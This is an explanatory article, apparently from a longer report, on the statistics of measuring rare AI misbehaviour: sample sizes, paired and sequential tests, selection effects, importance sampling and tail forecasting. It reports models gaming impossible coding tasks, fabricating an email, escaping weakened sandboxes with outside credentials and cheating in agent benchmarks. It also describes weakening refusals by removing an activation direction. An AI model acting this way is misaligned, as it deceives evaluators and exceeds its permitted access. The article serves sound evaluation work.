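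If the old model has six incidents on 200 tasks and the new model has none, b is 6 and c is 0. The p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, almost the same as from Fisher's test. Pairing changes the result much more when incidents cluster. Suppose each model's 200 runs are instead ten runs of each of 20 tasks, and all six of the old model's incidents come from one task. Fisher's test still gives 0.030, but the p-value by task is 1, because the models differ on only one task and a single difference always favors one model or the other.

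With repeated runs, the evaluator can calculate the difference between the two models' rates on each task and average the differences. The standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. When the models tend to game the same tasks, the differences vary less than the rates do, and the interval becomes narrower. The interval still relies on the normal approximation, so the permutation test that Kwon used is safer with few tasks or few incidents.

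Testing both models on the same tasks also prevents a change in the mix of tasks from looking like an improvement. Suppose both models game 10% of runs on one group of tasks and 1% on another. If 80% of the old model's runs come from the first group but only 20% of the new model's do, the pooled rate falls from 8.2% to 2.8% without any change in behavior. Hamin and Edelman drew their benchmark results from data collected for other purposes. They warn that the results may cover different sets of models and different numbers of samples per task or model, and they ask readers not to treat the figures as absolute claims about any model.

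### Selective comparisons

Even a correct test gives a misleading answer if someone used the results to choose what to compare. For example, a developer might test the new model only on tasks where the old one was caught gaming. Suppose both models have a 5% chance of gaming each of 100 tasks. The old model runs every task once and games five. If the new model then runs only those five, it has a 77% chance of gaming none of them. In that case, the rate on those tasks appears to have dropped from 100% to zero, although both models game at the same true rate.

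Rerunning the old model on the same five tasks would expose the error, because the old model would usually not game them either. A second bias would remain, because the developer chose the tasks based on the old model's weaknesses, and the new model may game different tasks. A fair comparison requires fresh runs of both models on the whole set.

Anthropic acknowledges a version of this problem in its behavioral audit of Mythos Preview. Some of the audit's scenarios continue real sessions in which Opus 4.6 or early versions of Mythos Preview had behaved recklessly. Anthropic notes that a new model would look better than it should if it behaved in equally concerning ways but in different scenarios. It expects the effect to be small and to favor mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose sessions it didn't use. It also says the results didn't vary much depending on which model supplied the sessions.

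Developers can also mislead themselves by choosing the best of several checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). Suppose five checkpoints each have a true gaming rate of 2%, and each gets 100 runs. Any one checkpoint has a 13% chance of showing no gaming, but the chance that at least one of the five shows none is 51%. A developer who releases that checkpoint and reports an upper bound of 3.0% is wrong to do so, because the calculation ignores how the checkpoint was selected.

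The best solution is to do new runs of the chosen checkpoint, because results that weren't used to choose it need no correction. Without new runs, the developer can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error of 5% by the number of checkpoints. With five checkpoints, each is allowed 1%, and the upper bound after 100 clean runs is 1 − 0.01^(1/100), or 4.5%.

A similar error occurs when a report covers many behaviors and highlights the ones with no incidents. If a model has a true rate of 1% for each of 20 behaviors, and each behavior gets 100 runs, about seven of the 20 will show no incidents. If an old model with exactly the same rates gets the same tests, about five behaviors will have incidents in the old model and none in the new one. About five others will show the reverse, but the announcement is less likely to mention them.

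Significance tests guard against this if the evaluator also corrects for the number of comparisons. For 20 behaviors, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each p-value from 0.05 to 0.0025. If both models have the same number of runs and the new model has zero incidents, the difference is then significant only if the old model has at least ten incidents, instead of six. The correction is unnecessary for a behavior that the evaluator named in advance as the main one.

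When many models are compared, chance can make a fix look worse than it is as well as better. Kouremetis had 22 models attempt the same 23 puzzles once under each of three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs, or 506 per prompt. The share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, or from about 167 runs to 43. But Kouremetis also reports that a prompt against cheating increased it in four models. With only 23 runs per model and prompt, a few increases could be luck. If a model cheats 10% of the time whatever the prompt, there is a 40% chance that it will cheat in more runs under the second prompt than under the first. A fairer test of these four results would compare the prompts puzzle by puzzle and correct for having examined 22 models.

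### Claude Mythos Preview and impossible coding problems

One of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview used coding problems with no honest solution. Anthropic states that the model "hacks at lower rates than all our previous models", but describes the rates as "slightly lower" in the chart's caption. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the system card, reports that Mythos Preview gamed 37.5% of the problems and Opus 4.6 gamed 45.0%, and that these rates fell to 20.0% and 37.5% when the models were told not to game.

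Neither the card's discussion of this test nor the summary gives the number of runs, but the best guess, inferred from the percentages, is 40 per rate. All four percentages are multiples of 2.5%, and 40 is the smallest number of runs that could produce them. With 80 runs per rate, all four counts would have to be even, which would happen by chance about one time in 16.

| Condition | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Fisher's p | 95% interval for the fall |
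|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra instruction | 18 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 0.65 | −14 to 28 points |
| Instruction not to game | 15 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 0.14 | −2 to 36 points |

If the counts are right, the test doesn't show that Mythos Preview games less than Opus 4.6 in either condition. Anthropic's sentence accurately describes the observed rates. With 80 runs per rate, the second comparison would have a p-value of about 0.02, so the conclusion depends on the missing count.

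Results for each problem would help too. If each model ran the same 40 problems once, the evidence for an improvement would be strongest when Mythos Preview gamed only problems that Opus 4.6 also gamed. Without the instruction, that would leave three problems that only Opus 4.6 gamed, and McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.25. With the instruction, it would leave seven, and the p-value would be 0.016. The p-value with the instruction would stay below 0.05 if Mythos Preview gamed one problem that Opus 4.6 didn't, but not if it gamed two.

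Anthropic's other test is stronger evidence. It gave the models impossible tasks on a graphical desktop, such as forwarding an email that didn't exist. Writing the email and forwarding it without asking counted as gaming. When instructed not to take such shortcuts, Opus 4.6 still did in 31.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 3.8%. This difference has a p-value of 0.03 even with the smallest counts that round to these percentages, 6 of 19 and 1 of 26. With a neutral prompt the rates were 24.0% and 13.3%, a gap that would need roughly 120 runs per model to be significant.

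### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the weakened sandbox

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic tested it in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and counted the scenarios in which the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a rate of 3.1%, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Claude Mythos 5. The headline of Kovacs (2026), *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, also mentions the improvement.

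Whether the headlines are right depends on the older model. If all three models faced the same number of scenarios, there must have been at least 359, because no smaller number can produce rates that round to both 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. With 359 scenarios, the counts would be 11 and 12, so the gap could be a single incident. A difference between 3.1% and 3.3% would be statistically significant only with about 60,000 independent scenarios per model.

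The data do support a large fall from Mythos 5. At 359 scenarios, its 39% rate is 140 incidents, and 140 against 11 for Mythos 5.2 supports at least a sixfold reduction. Strong clustering would weaken this evidence, but it would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap. The two figures alone don't show whether the change came with Mythos 5.2 or with Mythos 5.1, the version in between. Mythos 5.2 still showed the behavior in 3.1% of 359 scenarios, which gives a one-sided upper bound of 5.0%.

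### Gray Swan's tracker

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to rank 20 models by how often their agents cheat. A model's score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest score, 0.8%, and its GPT-6.2 Sol has 1.1%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest, 62.8%. It also reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times.

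The number of runs isn't clear from these figures. With one variant per scenario, there would be 125 runs and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. Sol's score of 1.1% isn't, so at least some scenarios must have more than one variant.

More variants and repeats wouldn't change the number of scenarios. Astra's average of 0.8% across 25 scenarios could come from cheating in about 20% of the runs of one scenario (0.8% × 25) and in none of the others, or from occasional cheating in several. If all the cheating came from one scenario, the upper bound on the share of similar scenarios that would produce cheating is 17.6%, the bound for 1 in 25. The number of independent observations may be lower than 25, because the scenarios share 11 environments.

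Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, and Faisal reports a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If this is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as a Wald interval from 140 independent runs. If Astra's effective sample size is also roughly 140, the comparison between the two models is like 1 incident against 6, with a p-value of about 0.12. Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 could therefore be due to chance, and its lead over Sol is even smaller. A comparison by scenario might distinguish the models better, and Gray Swan publishes data for each model and environment.

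Choosing the top model in a ranking also introduces a selection effect. The model with the lowest observed rate among 20 probably had some luck as well as a low true rate, so its observed rate would probably rise in a new set of scenarios. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so anyone who searches the ranking for significant differences will find some by chance.

Even with this uncertainty, scores of 0.8% and 62.8% can't plausibly come from the same true rate. The drop from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 also looks real. Opus 5 scored 14.1%, ten points higher than Opus 5.5, and if its effective sample size is also about 140, the interval for the difference is roughly 3 to 17 points. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers the results under the line "The end of reward hacking?" The tracker supports the claim that some new models game much less than others,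 but even the best score isn't zero.

### Large changes in small samples

Small comparisons can still be useful when the effect is large. If a change to a prompt or model takes an agent from gaming every run to gaming none, four runs before and four after give a p-value of 0.03. Developers looking for a fix can therefore test many ideas with a few runs each and save the long evaluations for the ones that work.

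The model gpt-5.6-sol had 14 incidents under a general warning and none under the explicit prohibition. From these counts, the ratio formula gives a fall of at least 76% in the incident rate, even though each condition had fewer than 100 runs.

The replication of METR's o3 result had only ten runs per condition. o3 gamed the training task in all 10 runs at first, but in only 3 of 10 when the researcher added one sentence warning that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification. Fisher's test gives p = 0.003, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop in the gaming rate is 29 to 89 percentage points.

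This result remains significant after correcting for selection. The researcher tried four changes to the prompt, and the other three failed: a note that copying the reference model wasn't allowed, a full rewrite with clearer instructions, and a version in the style of a message from a colleague. Multiplying the p-value by four gives 0.012, which is still below 0.05.

Ten runs were enough to show that the added sentence reduced o3's gaming on this task, as judged by another model, because the effect was so large. All ten runs used the same task, so they don't show whether the sentence would work on others. Three of the runs still had gaming, so the sentence didn't eliminate it.

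## Choosing the number of tasks and runs

Ten runs per condition were enough for o3 because the added warning had a large effect. An evaluator planning a test doesn't yet know how large the effect will be, so they must choose the number of runs based on the claim the results should support. The simplest case is independent runs, each on a new task.

### Plans that allow a few incidents

Factories have the same problem when they inspect a batch of goods. An acceptance plan (n, c) tests n items and accepts the batch if c or fewer are defective. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* uses (52, 3) as its example. That plan would accept a large batch with 5% defects 74% of the time.

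To support the claim that an agent games less than 1% of runs, the evaluator chooses c, the most incidents an agent can have and still pass, and then finds n, the smallest number of runs for which an agent with a true rate of exactly 1% would pass at most 5% of the time. With c = 0, this is the zero-count formula. The last three columns give the chance that an agent with a lower true rate passes.

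| Incidents allowed | Runs | True rate 0.5% | True rate 0.2% | True rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 76% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 87% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 93% | 99% |

All four plans protect equally well against an agent with a true rate of 1%. The zero-incident plan needs the fewest runs, but **an agent with a true rate of 0.5%, half the threshold, passes it only 22% of the time.** Raising that agent's chance of passing to 80% takes about 1,940 runs, with up to 12 incidents allowed. If the true rate is near 0.1%, a plan with 473 runs gives a 92% chance of passing, so it helps to have a rough estimate of the rate before choosing a plan.

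### Runs needed to compare two models

Showing that a rate fell usually takes many more runs than showing that it is below a threshold. Suppose the old model's true rate is p₁, the new model's is p₂, and each gets n independent runs. The standard error of the observed difference is

SE = √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n).

The difference is significant at the two-sided 5% level if it exceeds about 1.96 SE. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 SE, the observed one would fall short half the time, so the power would be only 50%. For 80% power the true difference has to be another 0.84 SE larger, because a normal variable exceeds a point 0.84 standard deviations below its average 80% of the time. So p₁ − p₂ must equal 2.80 SE. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

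n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes 7.85 × 0.014875 / 0.000025, or about 4,700 runs per model, and the evaluator has to distinguish about 47 incidents from 23. Detecting a fall from 2% to 0.2% takes only about 520 runs per model, with about 10 incidents to distinguish from one.

According to Kaur, detecting a drop in the rate from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670 runs per model, or 3,679 with a one-sided test. Kaur warns against confusing this comparison with certifying a single model. AdvBench's 520 prompts are more than enough for the zero-incident plan at 1%, but in Kaur's simulations they had only 22.6% power to detect the drop from 1% to 0.5%. Even the suite with 2,100 prompts had only 59.3% power.

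Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With 520 runs per model, the observed difference must be about one percentage point to be significant, but the true difference is half a point. Any significant improvement will therefore look at least about twice as large as it is.

The formula relies on the normal approximation, and exact tests need somewhat more runs. With 523 runs per model, Fisher's test has about 78% power to detect the fall from 2% to 0.2%, and reaching 80% takes around 545. Detecting the halving of a 1% rate with 80% power takes about 5,100 runs per model. When either model is likely to have only a few incidents, it is safer to calculate the planned test's power directly, by adding up the probabilities of all the pairs of counts that would give a significant result.

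The evaluator also has to choose the difference worth detecting before seeing any data, as Kaur's reporting template requires. That choice can greatly change the number of tasks needed. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed comparisons between agents using only part of each benchmark's tasks. When any lead counted, 15% of the tasks were enough on AppWorld, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. On SWE-bench Lite, more than a quarter of the comparisons were still unresolved with 95% of the tasks. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, 35% of SWE-bench Lite's tasks were enough.

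### New tasks or more repeats

These sample sizes assume a new task for every run, which few evaluators can afford. With m tasks and k runs of each, Miller's formula for the variance of the observed rate becomes

B/m + W/(mk),

where B is the variance of the true rates between tasks and W is the average variance within a task. In terms of the intraclass correlation ρ, B is ρp(1 − p) and W is (1 − ρ)p(1 − p). Extra repeats shrink only the second term, but new tasks shrink both. For example, with a true rate of 2% and ρ = 0.5:

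| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, 10 runs each | 200 | 2.3 points |
| 20 tasks, 20 runs each | 400 | 2.3 points |
| 40 tasks, 10 runs each | 400 | 1.6 points |
| 200 tasks, 1 run each | 200 | 1.0 point |

Doubling the repeats on the same 20 tasks takes another 200 runs and barely improves the estimate. If the total number of runs is fixed, W/(mk) is fixed too, and the best way to estimate the average rate is to run as many different tasks as possible, once each.

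Agents can be very consistent on a given task. In *ContractBench* (2026), which gives agents jobs with time limits and other constraints, 86.6% of model-task pairs had the same result in all three runs. Eight tasks produced most of the variation, and the other 25 were essentially deterministic, so a third run of any of those 25 added almost no information. These results measure success, however, and gaming may be less consistent.

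Repeats are worth more when tasks vary little or cost a lot to write. If a new task costs as much as c runs, the number of repeats that gives the smallest variance for a fixed budget is

k = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ).

With c = 20, this is between 4 and 5 runs per task if ρ is 0.5, and about 13 if ρ is 0.1. Repeats also help more when the agent's results on the same task vary more between runs. In an example from Miller with 198 questions and widely varying success rates, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

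The calculation changes if the goal is to find any gaming at all and the supply of tasks is limited. Suppose one task in ten is vulnerable, and the agent games a vulnerable task in 20% of its runs. The true rate is again 2%. Running each of 20 tasks once gives a 33% chance of catching the agent gaming at least once, and running each five times gives a 75% chance. Running 100 tasks once each gives an 87% chance. Matching that with the original 20 tasks would take 15 runs of each. More runs of those 20 tasks could never raise the chance above 88%, because there is a 12% chance that none of them is vulnerable.

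Adding new tasks is better than repeating old ones, but an evaluator who can't get new tasks should repeat the old ones. Repeats are essential for a claim about a particular task. If the agent games that task in 10% of runs, a single run will probably show no gaming, and the evaluator needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Stopping when the results look good

All the plans so far fix the number of runs in advance. Another approach is to stop once the results look good enough. *AdaStop* (2026), which describes a method for deciding when to stop checking a neural network's outputs for faults, lists two such rules. One stops after a set number of consecutive outputs without a fault, and the other stops when the upper end of a Wilson interval falls below a threshold. Both are sensible ways to save money on checking, but neither justifies the usual confidence statement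 about the fault rate.

The first rule amounts to restarting the count after every incident, so every agent passes eventually. The second rule counts every incident but still gives an agent repeated chances to pass. Suppose an evaluator recalculates the exact upper bound after each run and stops when it falls below 1%. That happens at 299 runs with no incidents, 473 with one, 628 with two and 773 with three, the same numbers as in the table of plans. The evaluator is therefore using all the plans in turn. An agent with a true rate of 1% has a 5.0% chance of passing at the first step, 7.6% by the second, 9.3% by the third and 10.7% by the fourth. If the number of runs has no limit, an agent at exactly 1% is certain to pass eventually.

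Early stopping can also distort the estimated rate. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested a Bayesian stopping rule on data with a true success rate of 0.65%. With a lenient setting, the rule stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With a stricter setting, it stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. The rare outcome here was success, but the same arithmetic applies to rare gaming.

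### Testing again after a fix

After an incident, developers usually change the prompt, retrain the model or repair the environment, and then test again. In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) explain why it may not be cautious to treat the result as a completely new system and make it pass the full test from the start.

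In one case, software that shuts down a nuclear reactor had to be shown, with 99% confidence, to fail in fewer than one in 1,000 demands, which takes about 4,600 demands without a failure. After a failure, engineers would repair the fault and repeat the test. But even if the repairs never improve anything, the software will eventually pass, whatever its failure rate.

Littlewood and Wright instead keep the earlier failures in the count and assume that the repair changed nothing. Under a uniform prior, one failure raises the required total from 4,602 demands to 6,635. The repaired software must therefore complete another 5,635 demands without failing if the failure came on demand 1,000, but only 2,033 if it came on demand 4,602. They found this leniency undesirable and preferred a requirement about future performance, such as a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands. That requirement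 also takes 4,602 demands if none fails, but 9,229 if one does, so the test after the repair is always longer than the test before it.

The required number of runs also depends heavily on the prior. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) specifies only part of the prior and assumes the worst about the rest. For the same requirement, one version of this method needs 46,861 demands if none fail and 52,320 if one does.

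Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that their method doesn't account for repairs that make the software worse. This is a serious gap for AI agents, because retraining can change behavior far beyond the incident that prompted it. There is a good case for restarting the test after retraining, since the old runs came from a different model. But each version then has its own 5% chance of passing by luck, as it does when choosing among several checkpoints.

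*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for programs that repeatedly edit themselves and keep an edit if it passes a test. Each round gets its own permitted error, and these errors add up to no more than the total permitted error. For example, a developer could allow 2.5% for the first version, 1.25% for the second, 0.625% for the third, and so on. At a threshold of 1%, the zero-incident tests then take 368, 437 and 505 runs. Each further version needs about 69 more runs than the one before, and the chance that any version at or above 1% passes stays below 5%, however many versions there are. Each version needs fresh tasks, because an agent whose behavior has been repaired on the old tasks can be expected to do well on them.

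### Tests that allow repeated looks

An evaluator can also check the results after every run without inflating the error, if the test is designed for it from the start. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (1945) does this by comparing two possible rates. It is easiest to understand as a series of bets. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) also uses a betting approach.

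Suppose a developer wants to show that an agent's gaming rate is below 1% and expects the true rate to be about 0.2%. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the rate is 1%:

- After a clean run, multiply the stake by 0.998/0.99 = 1.0081.
- After an incident, multiply it by 0.002/0.01 = 0.2.

If the true rate is 1%, these bets are fair, because 0.99 × 1.0081 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1. If it is higher, they lose money on average. A gambler whose bets are fair or worse has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. So the evaluator can stop as soon as the stake reaches 20 and state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, no matter how often anyone checked the results along the way.

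Without incidents, the stake reaches 20 after 373 runs. Each incident adds 200 clean runs to that total. The evaluator also needs a rule for giving up, and could stop when the stake falls to one tenth. This happens if there are two incidents in the first 115 runs or three in the first 316. Under these rules, an agent with a true rate of 0.2% passes about 94% of the time, after about 550 runs on average. The fixed plan with a similar chance of passing takes 773 runs. An agent with a true rate of 1% usually fails, after a little over 300 runs on average.

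The drawbacks are that an agent with a perfect record needs 373 runs to pass instead of 299, and that the length of the test can't be known beforehand. If the agent's rate is near 0.5%, the stake can stay between the two limits for a long time. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, a standard for testing manufactured goods, defines its plans by a similar pair of rates, one that should usually pass and one that should usually fail.

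The bets are fair only if each run has at least a 1% chance of an incident, given the earlier results. Repeated runs of one task break this condition, because a clean first run makes a clean second run more likely. The evaluator should use a new task for each run, in random order, or treat all the runs of a task as one observation.

### Confidence sequences

Wald's test compares the rate with one threshold. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after every run, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval has that probability only at one sample size chosen in advance. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) shows that, with a confidence sequence, the evaluator may stop for any reason or continue past the planned end. In the paper's main comparison, the sequence's intervals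 are less than twice as wide as ordinary ones.

Near zero the cost can be higher. Pace and Salvan (2020), in *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences*, describe a method that Herbert Robbins published in 1970. For each candidate rate, calculate the probability of the observed results, and keep the candidate if this is at least 5% of the average probability over all rates. With no incidents in n runs, and all rates weighted equally, the average is 1/(n + 1). The upper bound is therefore

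1 − (0.05/(n + 1))^(1/n).

After 299 clean runs, this gives an upper bound of 2.9%, compared with 1.0% for the fixed plan. Getting the bound below 1% takes 984 clean runs. Much of the increase over the fixed plan comes from giving equal weight to rates such as 50%, which are irrelevant to an agent that seldom games. The guarantee also holds for other weights, as long as the evaluator chooses them before seeing the data. Using a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 199, which has a mean of 0.5%, reduces the number of clean runs needed to 410.

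A poor choice of method can require far more runs. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a confidence sequence whose width doesn't depend on the observed rate, even though counts vary much less when incidents are rare. Its formula would require more than 32,000 runs without an incident to establish that the rate is below 1%.

When differences are large, sequential methods can avoid most of the evaluations. Wang and colleagues tested their method on six recorded series in which a model rewrote its own instructions. The method reached a correct decision in every round, using an average of 19.4% of the available scores. Choosing questions adaptively helps less reliably. Hsu and Shekhar found that picking questions at random sometimes worked better than their adaptive rules.

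No stopping rule changes how the required number of runs grows as the threshold falls. For a threshold of 0.01%, the betting test above would need about 37,000 clean runs, so claims about rates that low usually have to be based on indirect estimates.

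## Estimating rates too low to observe directly

An evaluator can estimate a very low rate by making the behavior more common in the test and correcting for this in the calculation. The result can be far below 3/n, but the correction always relies on an assumption that the runs don't confirm. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate can be off by a factor of thousands.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the evaluator replaces the model under test, called the target, with a proposal, usually a modified copy that misbehaves much more often. Each incident then gets a weight, which is the probability that the target would produce exactly that transcript divided by the probability that the proposal would. The estimated rate is

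(1/n) × Σ wᵢhᵢ, with wᵢ = P_target(xᵢ) / P_proposal(xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the transcript of run i, and hᵢ is 1 for an incident and 0 for a clean run. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many evaluations equals the true rate, as long as the proposal can produce every incident that the target can.

Suppose the target games in two ways. It copies a hidden answer file in 0.002% of runs and edits the tests in 0.008%, so its true rate of gaming is 0.01%. For simplicity, treat each way as a single possible transcript. A good proposal makes both 5,000 times as common, so it copies the file in 10% of runs and edits the tests in 40%. Every incident then has a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. 100 runs from the proposal will produce about 50 incidents, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.0002 / 100 = 0.01%. The standard error is a tenth of the true rate. Direct sampling would need about a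 million runs to be as precise.

Under a bad proposal, the agent copies the file in 50% of runs but edits the tests in only 0.01%. The weights are now 0.00004 for copying and 0.8 for editing. About 99% of 100-run evaluations will include no test edits and give an estimate near 0.002%, a fifth of the true rate. In nearly all the others, a single edit raises the estimate to about 0.8%, which is 80 times too high. The estimates still average to the true rate, but almost no single evaluation comes close to it.

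Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two requirements for a good proposal. As a multiple of the squared true rate, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

where r is the share of the proposal's runs with an incident. D measures how far the mix of incidents differs from the target's mix, and is zero if the proposal makes every kind of incident more common by the same factor. Both proposals in the example have an r of about 50%, but D is 0 for the good one and about 3,200 for the bad one. The bad proposal's standard error is eight times the true rate, barely better than the ten times that 100 ordinary runs would give.

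The evaluator usually can't see this problem in the data. A common check calculates an effective sample size from the weights, (Σw)²/Σw². In the 99% of evaluations without a test edit, all the incidents have the same weight, so the effective sample size equals the number of incidents, its highest possible value. It falls to about 1 only after an edit appears. Yang and colleagues warn that evaluators can't use the observed weights to verify that the proposal covers unobserved incidents.

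### Tests on harmful answers and rare words

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to five open models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Olmo 3, Phi-4 and two versions of Llama 3. For each model, they compared the average internal activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing that direction produced a copy that refused less often. They kept the copy close to the original by blending the two models' predictions or switching back to the original after the first part of an answer.

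The test used the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words at random according to their probabilities and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Importance sampling produced similar probability estimates with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many answers. According to Angell and colleagues, 500 answers are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

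The estimator is unbiased, but its error has no guaranteed limit. The comparison is also weak evidence about the lowest estimates, because it left out requests with no harmful answers among the 10,000 sampled. One harmful answer in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.0003% to 0.056%. For one request, the method estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at 5 × 10⁻¹², or one in 200 billion, which is too low for any direct test to check.

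Even a correct estimate for one request may not apply to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request. The most harmful paraphrase of that Phi-4 request had an estimated probability of 0.15%, 300 million times higher than the original's. Direct sampling supported the general pattern: in 100 answers per request, Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to 5% of the original requests and 31% of their worst paraphrases.

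To check estimates of lower probabilities, Yang and colleagues chose events whose probabilities they could calculate independently, such as whether a particular word appears in the output. They trained the proposal's weights to make the word more common while penalizing departures from the original model. On GPT-2 Small, for events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of 15 of the true probability. Each estimate used only 128 outputs, but training the proposal for each event took another 38,400 outputs.

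Because of the training it requires, importance sampling saves computation only for very rare events. When the event was three words in a fixed order, the method took more computation than direct sampling at a probability of one in 10,000, but 35 times less at one in 800,000. It worked less well when the words could appear in any order, because the proposal then had to cover more ways for the event to occur. Gaming presents the same difficulty, since an agent may have several shortcuts and the evaluator may know of only one.

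### Lower bounds from searching possible answers

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses exact probabilities in a different way. It treats all possible answers to one prompt as a tree in which each branch is a next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that answer. The algorithm searches for harmful answers, using the model's internal activations as a guide, and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The total is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer to that prompt, but a safety claim needs an upper bound.

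The total is a lower bound on the probability of harm, as defined by the harm detector. Missing some harmful answers only lowers the bound. Because the search uses no random sampling, the bound holds with certainty instead of 95% confidence.

In one test, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and an answer counted as harmful if it named any of three acids. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the search proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 4.25 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 2.4 million. Direct sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers and gave a Clopper-Pearson upper bound of 5.2%. For Phi-4 and a similar request, the lower bound was 2.27 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the upper bound was 28.4% or less, depending on the settings.

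The two bounds for Llama differ by a factor of more than 100,000, and the search raises only the lower one. It can show that a harmful answer has at least a certain probability, which a record with no harmful answers can't do. Showing that harm is rare requires an upper bound, and the upper bounds in Nazeri and colleagues' tables come from ordinary sampling, so certifying a low rate still takes as many clean answers as it would without the search.

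### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Some queries are much more likely than others to produce bad behavior. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the riskiest queries in a small test to predict the riskiest one in a much larger set. They first estimate each query's elicitation probability, p, the share of its responses that would show the behavior. They then convert p to a score,

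ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and take the ten highest scores. For each one, they calculate S, the fraction of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line:

ln S = aψ + b.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, predicts such a line in the far tail of many distributions. One can forecast the worst of n queries by setting S to 1/n, solving for ψ, and converting ψ back to a probability.

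For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1% (10⁻², at S = 1/1,000) and the tenth riskiest has 0.1% (10⁻³, at S = 1/100). The straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the exponent by the same factor, here 3/2, or 1.5. The forecast is therefore 10^−1.33, or 4.6%, for the worst of 10,000 queries, and 10^−0.89, or 13%, for the worst of 100,000.

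The result depends heavily on a few queries. If the riskiest query had a probability of 0.5% instead of 1%, the line through the same two points would predict 4.4% for 100,000 queries instead of 13%. Fitting ten points makes the line more stable, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts still depend on which queries happen to be in the test.

Their main experiment used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each query, they calculated the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which kept the experiment affordable because it didn't require generating any answers. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Of the misuse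 forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

The tail forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders on average and was too low 72% of the time. If 72% of the tail forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average for the overall average to be 1.7.

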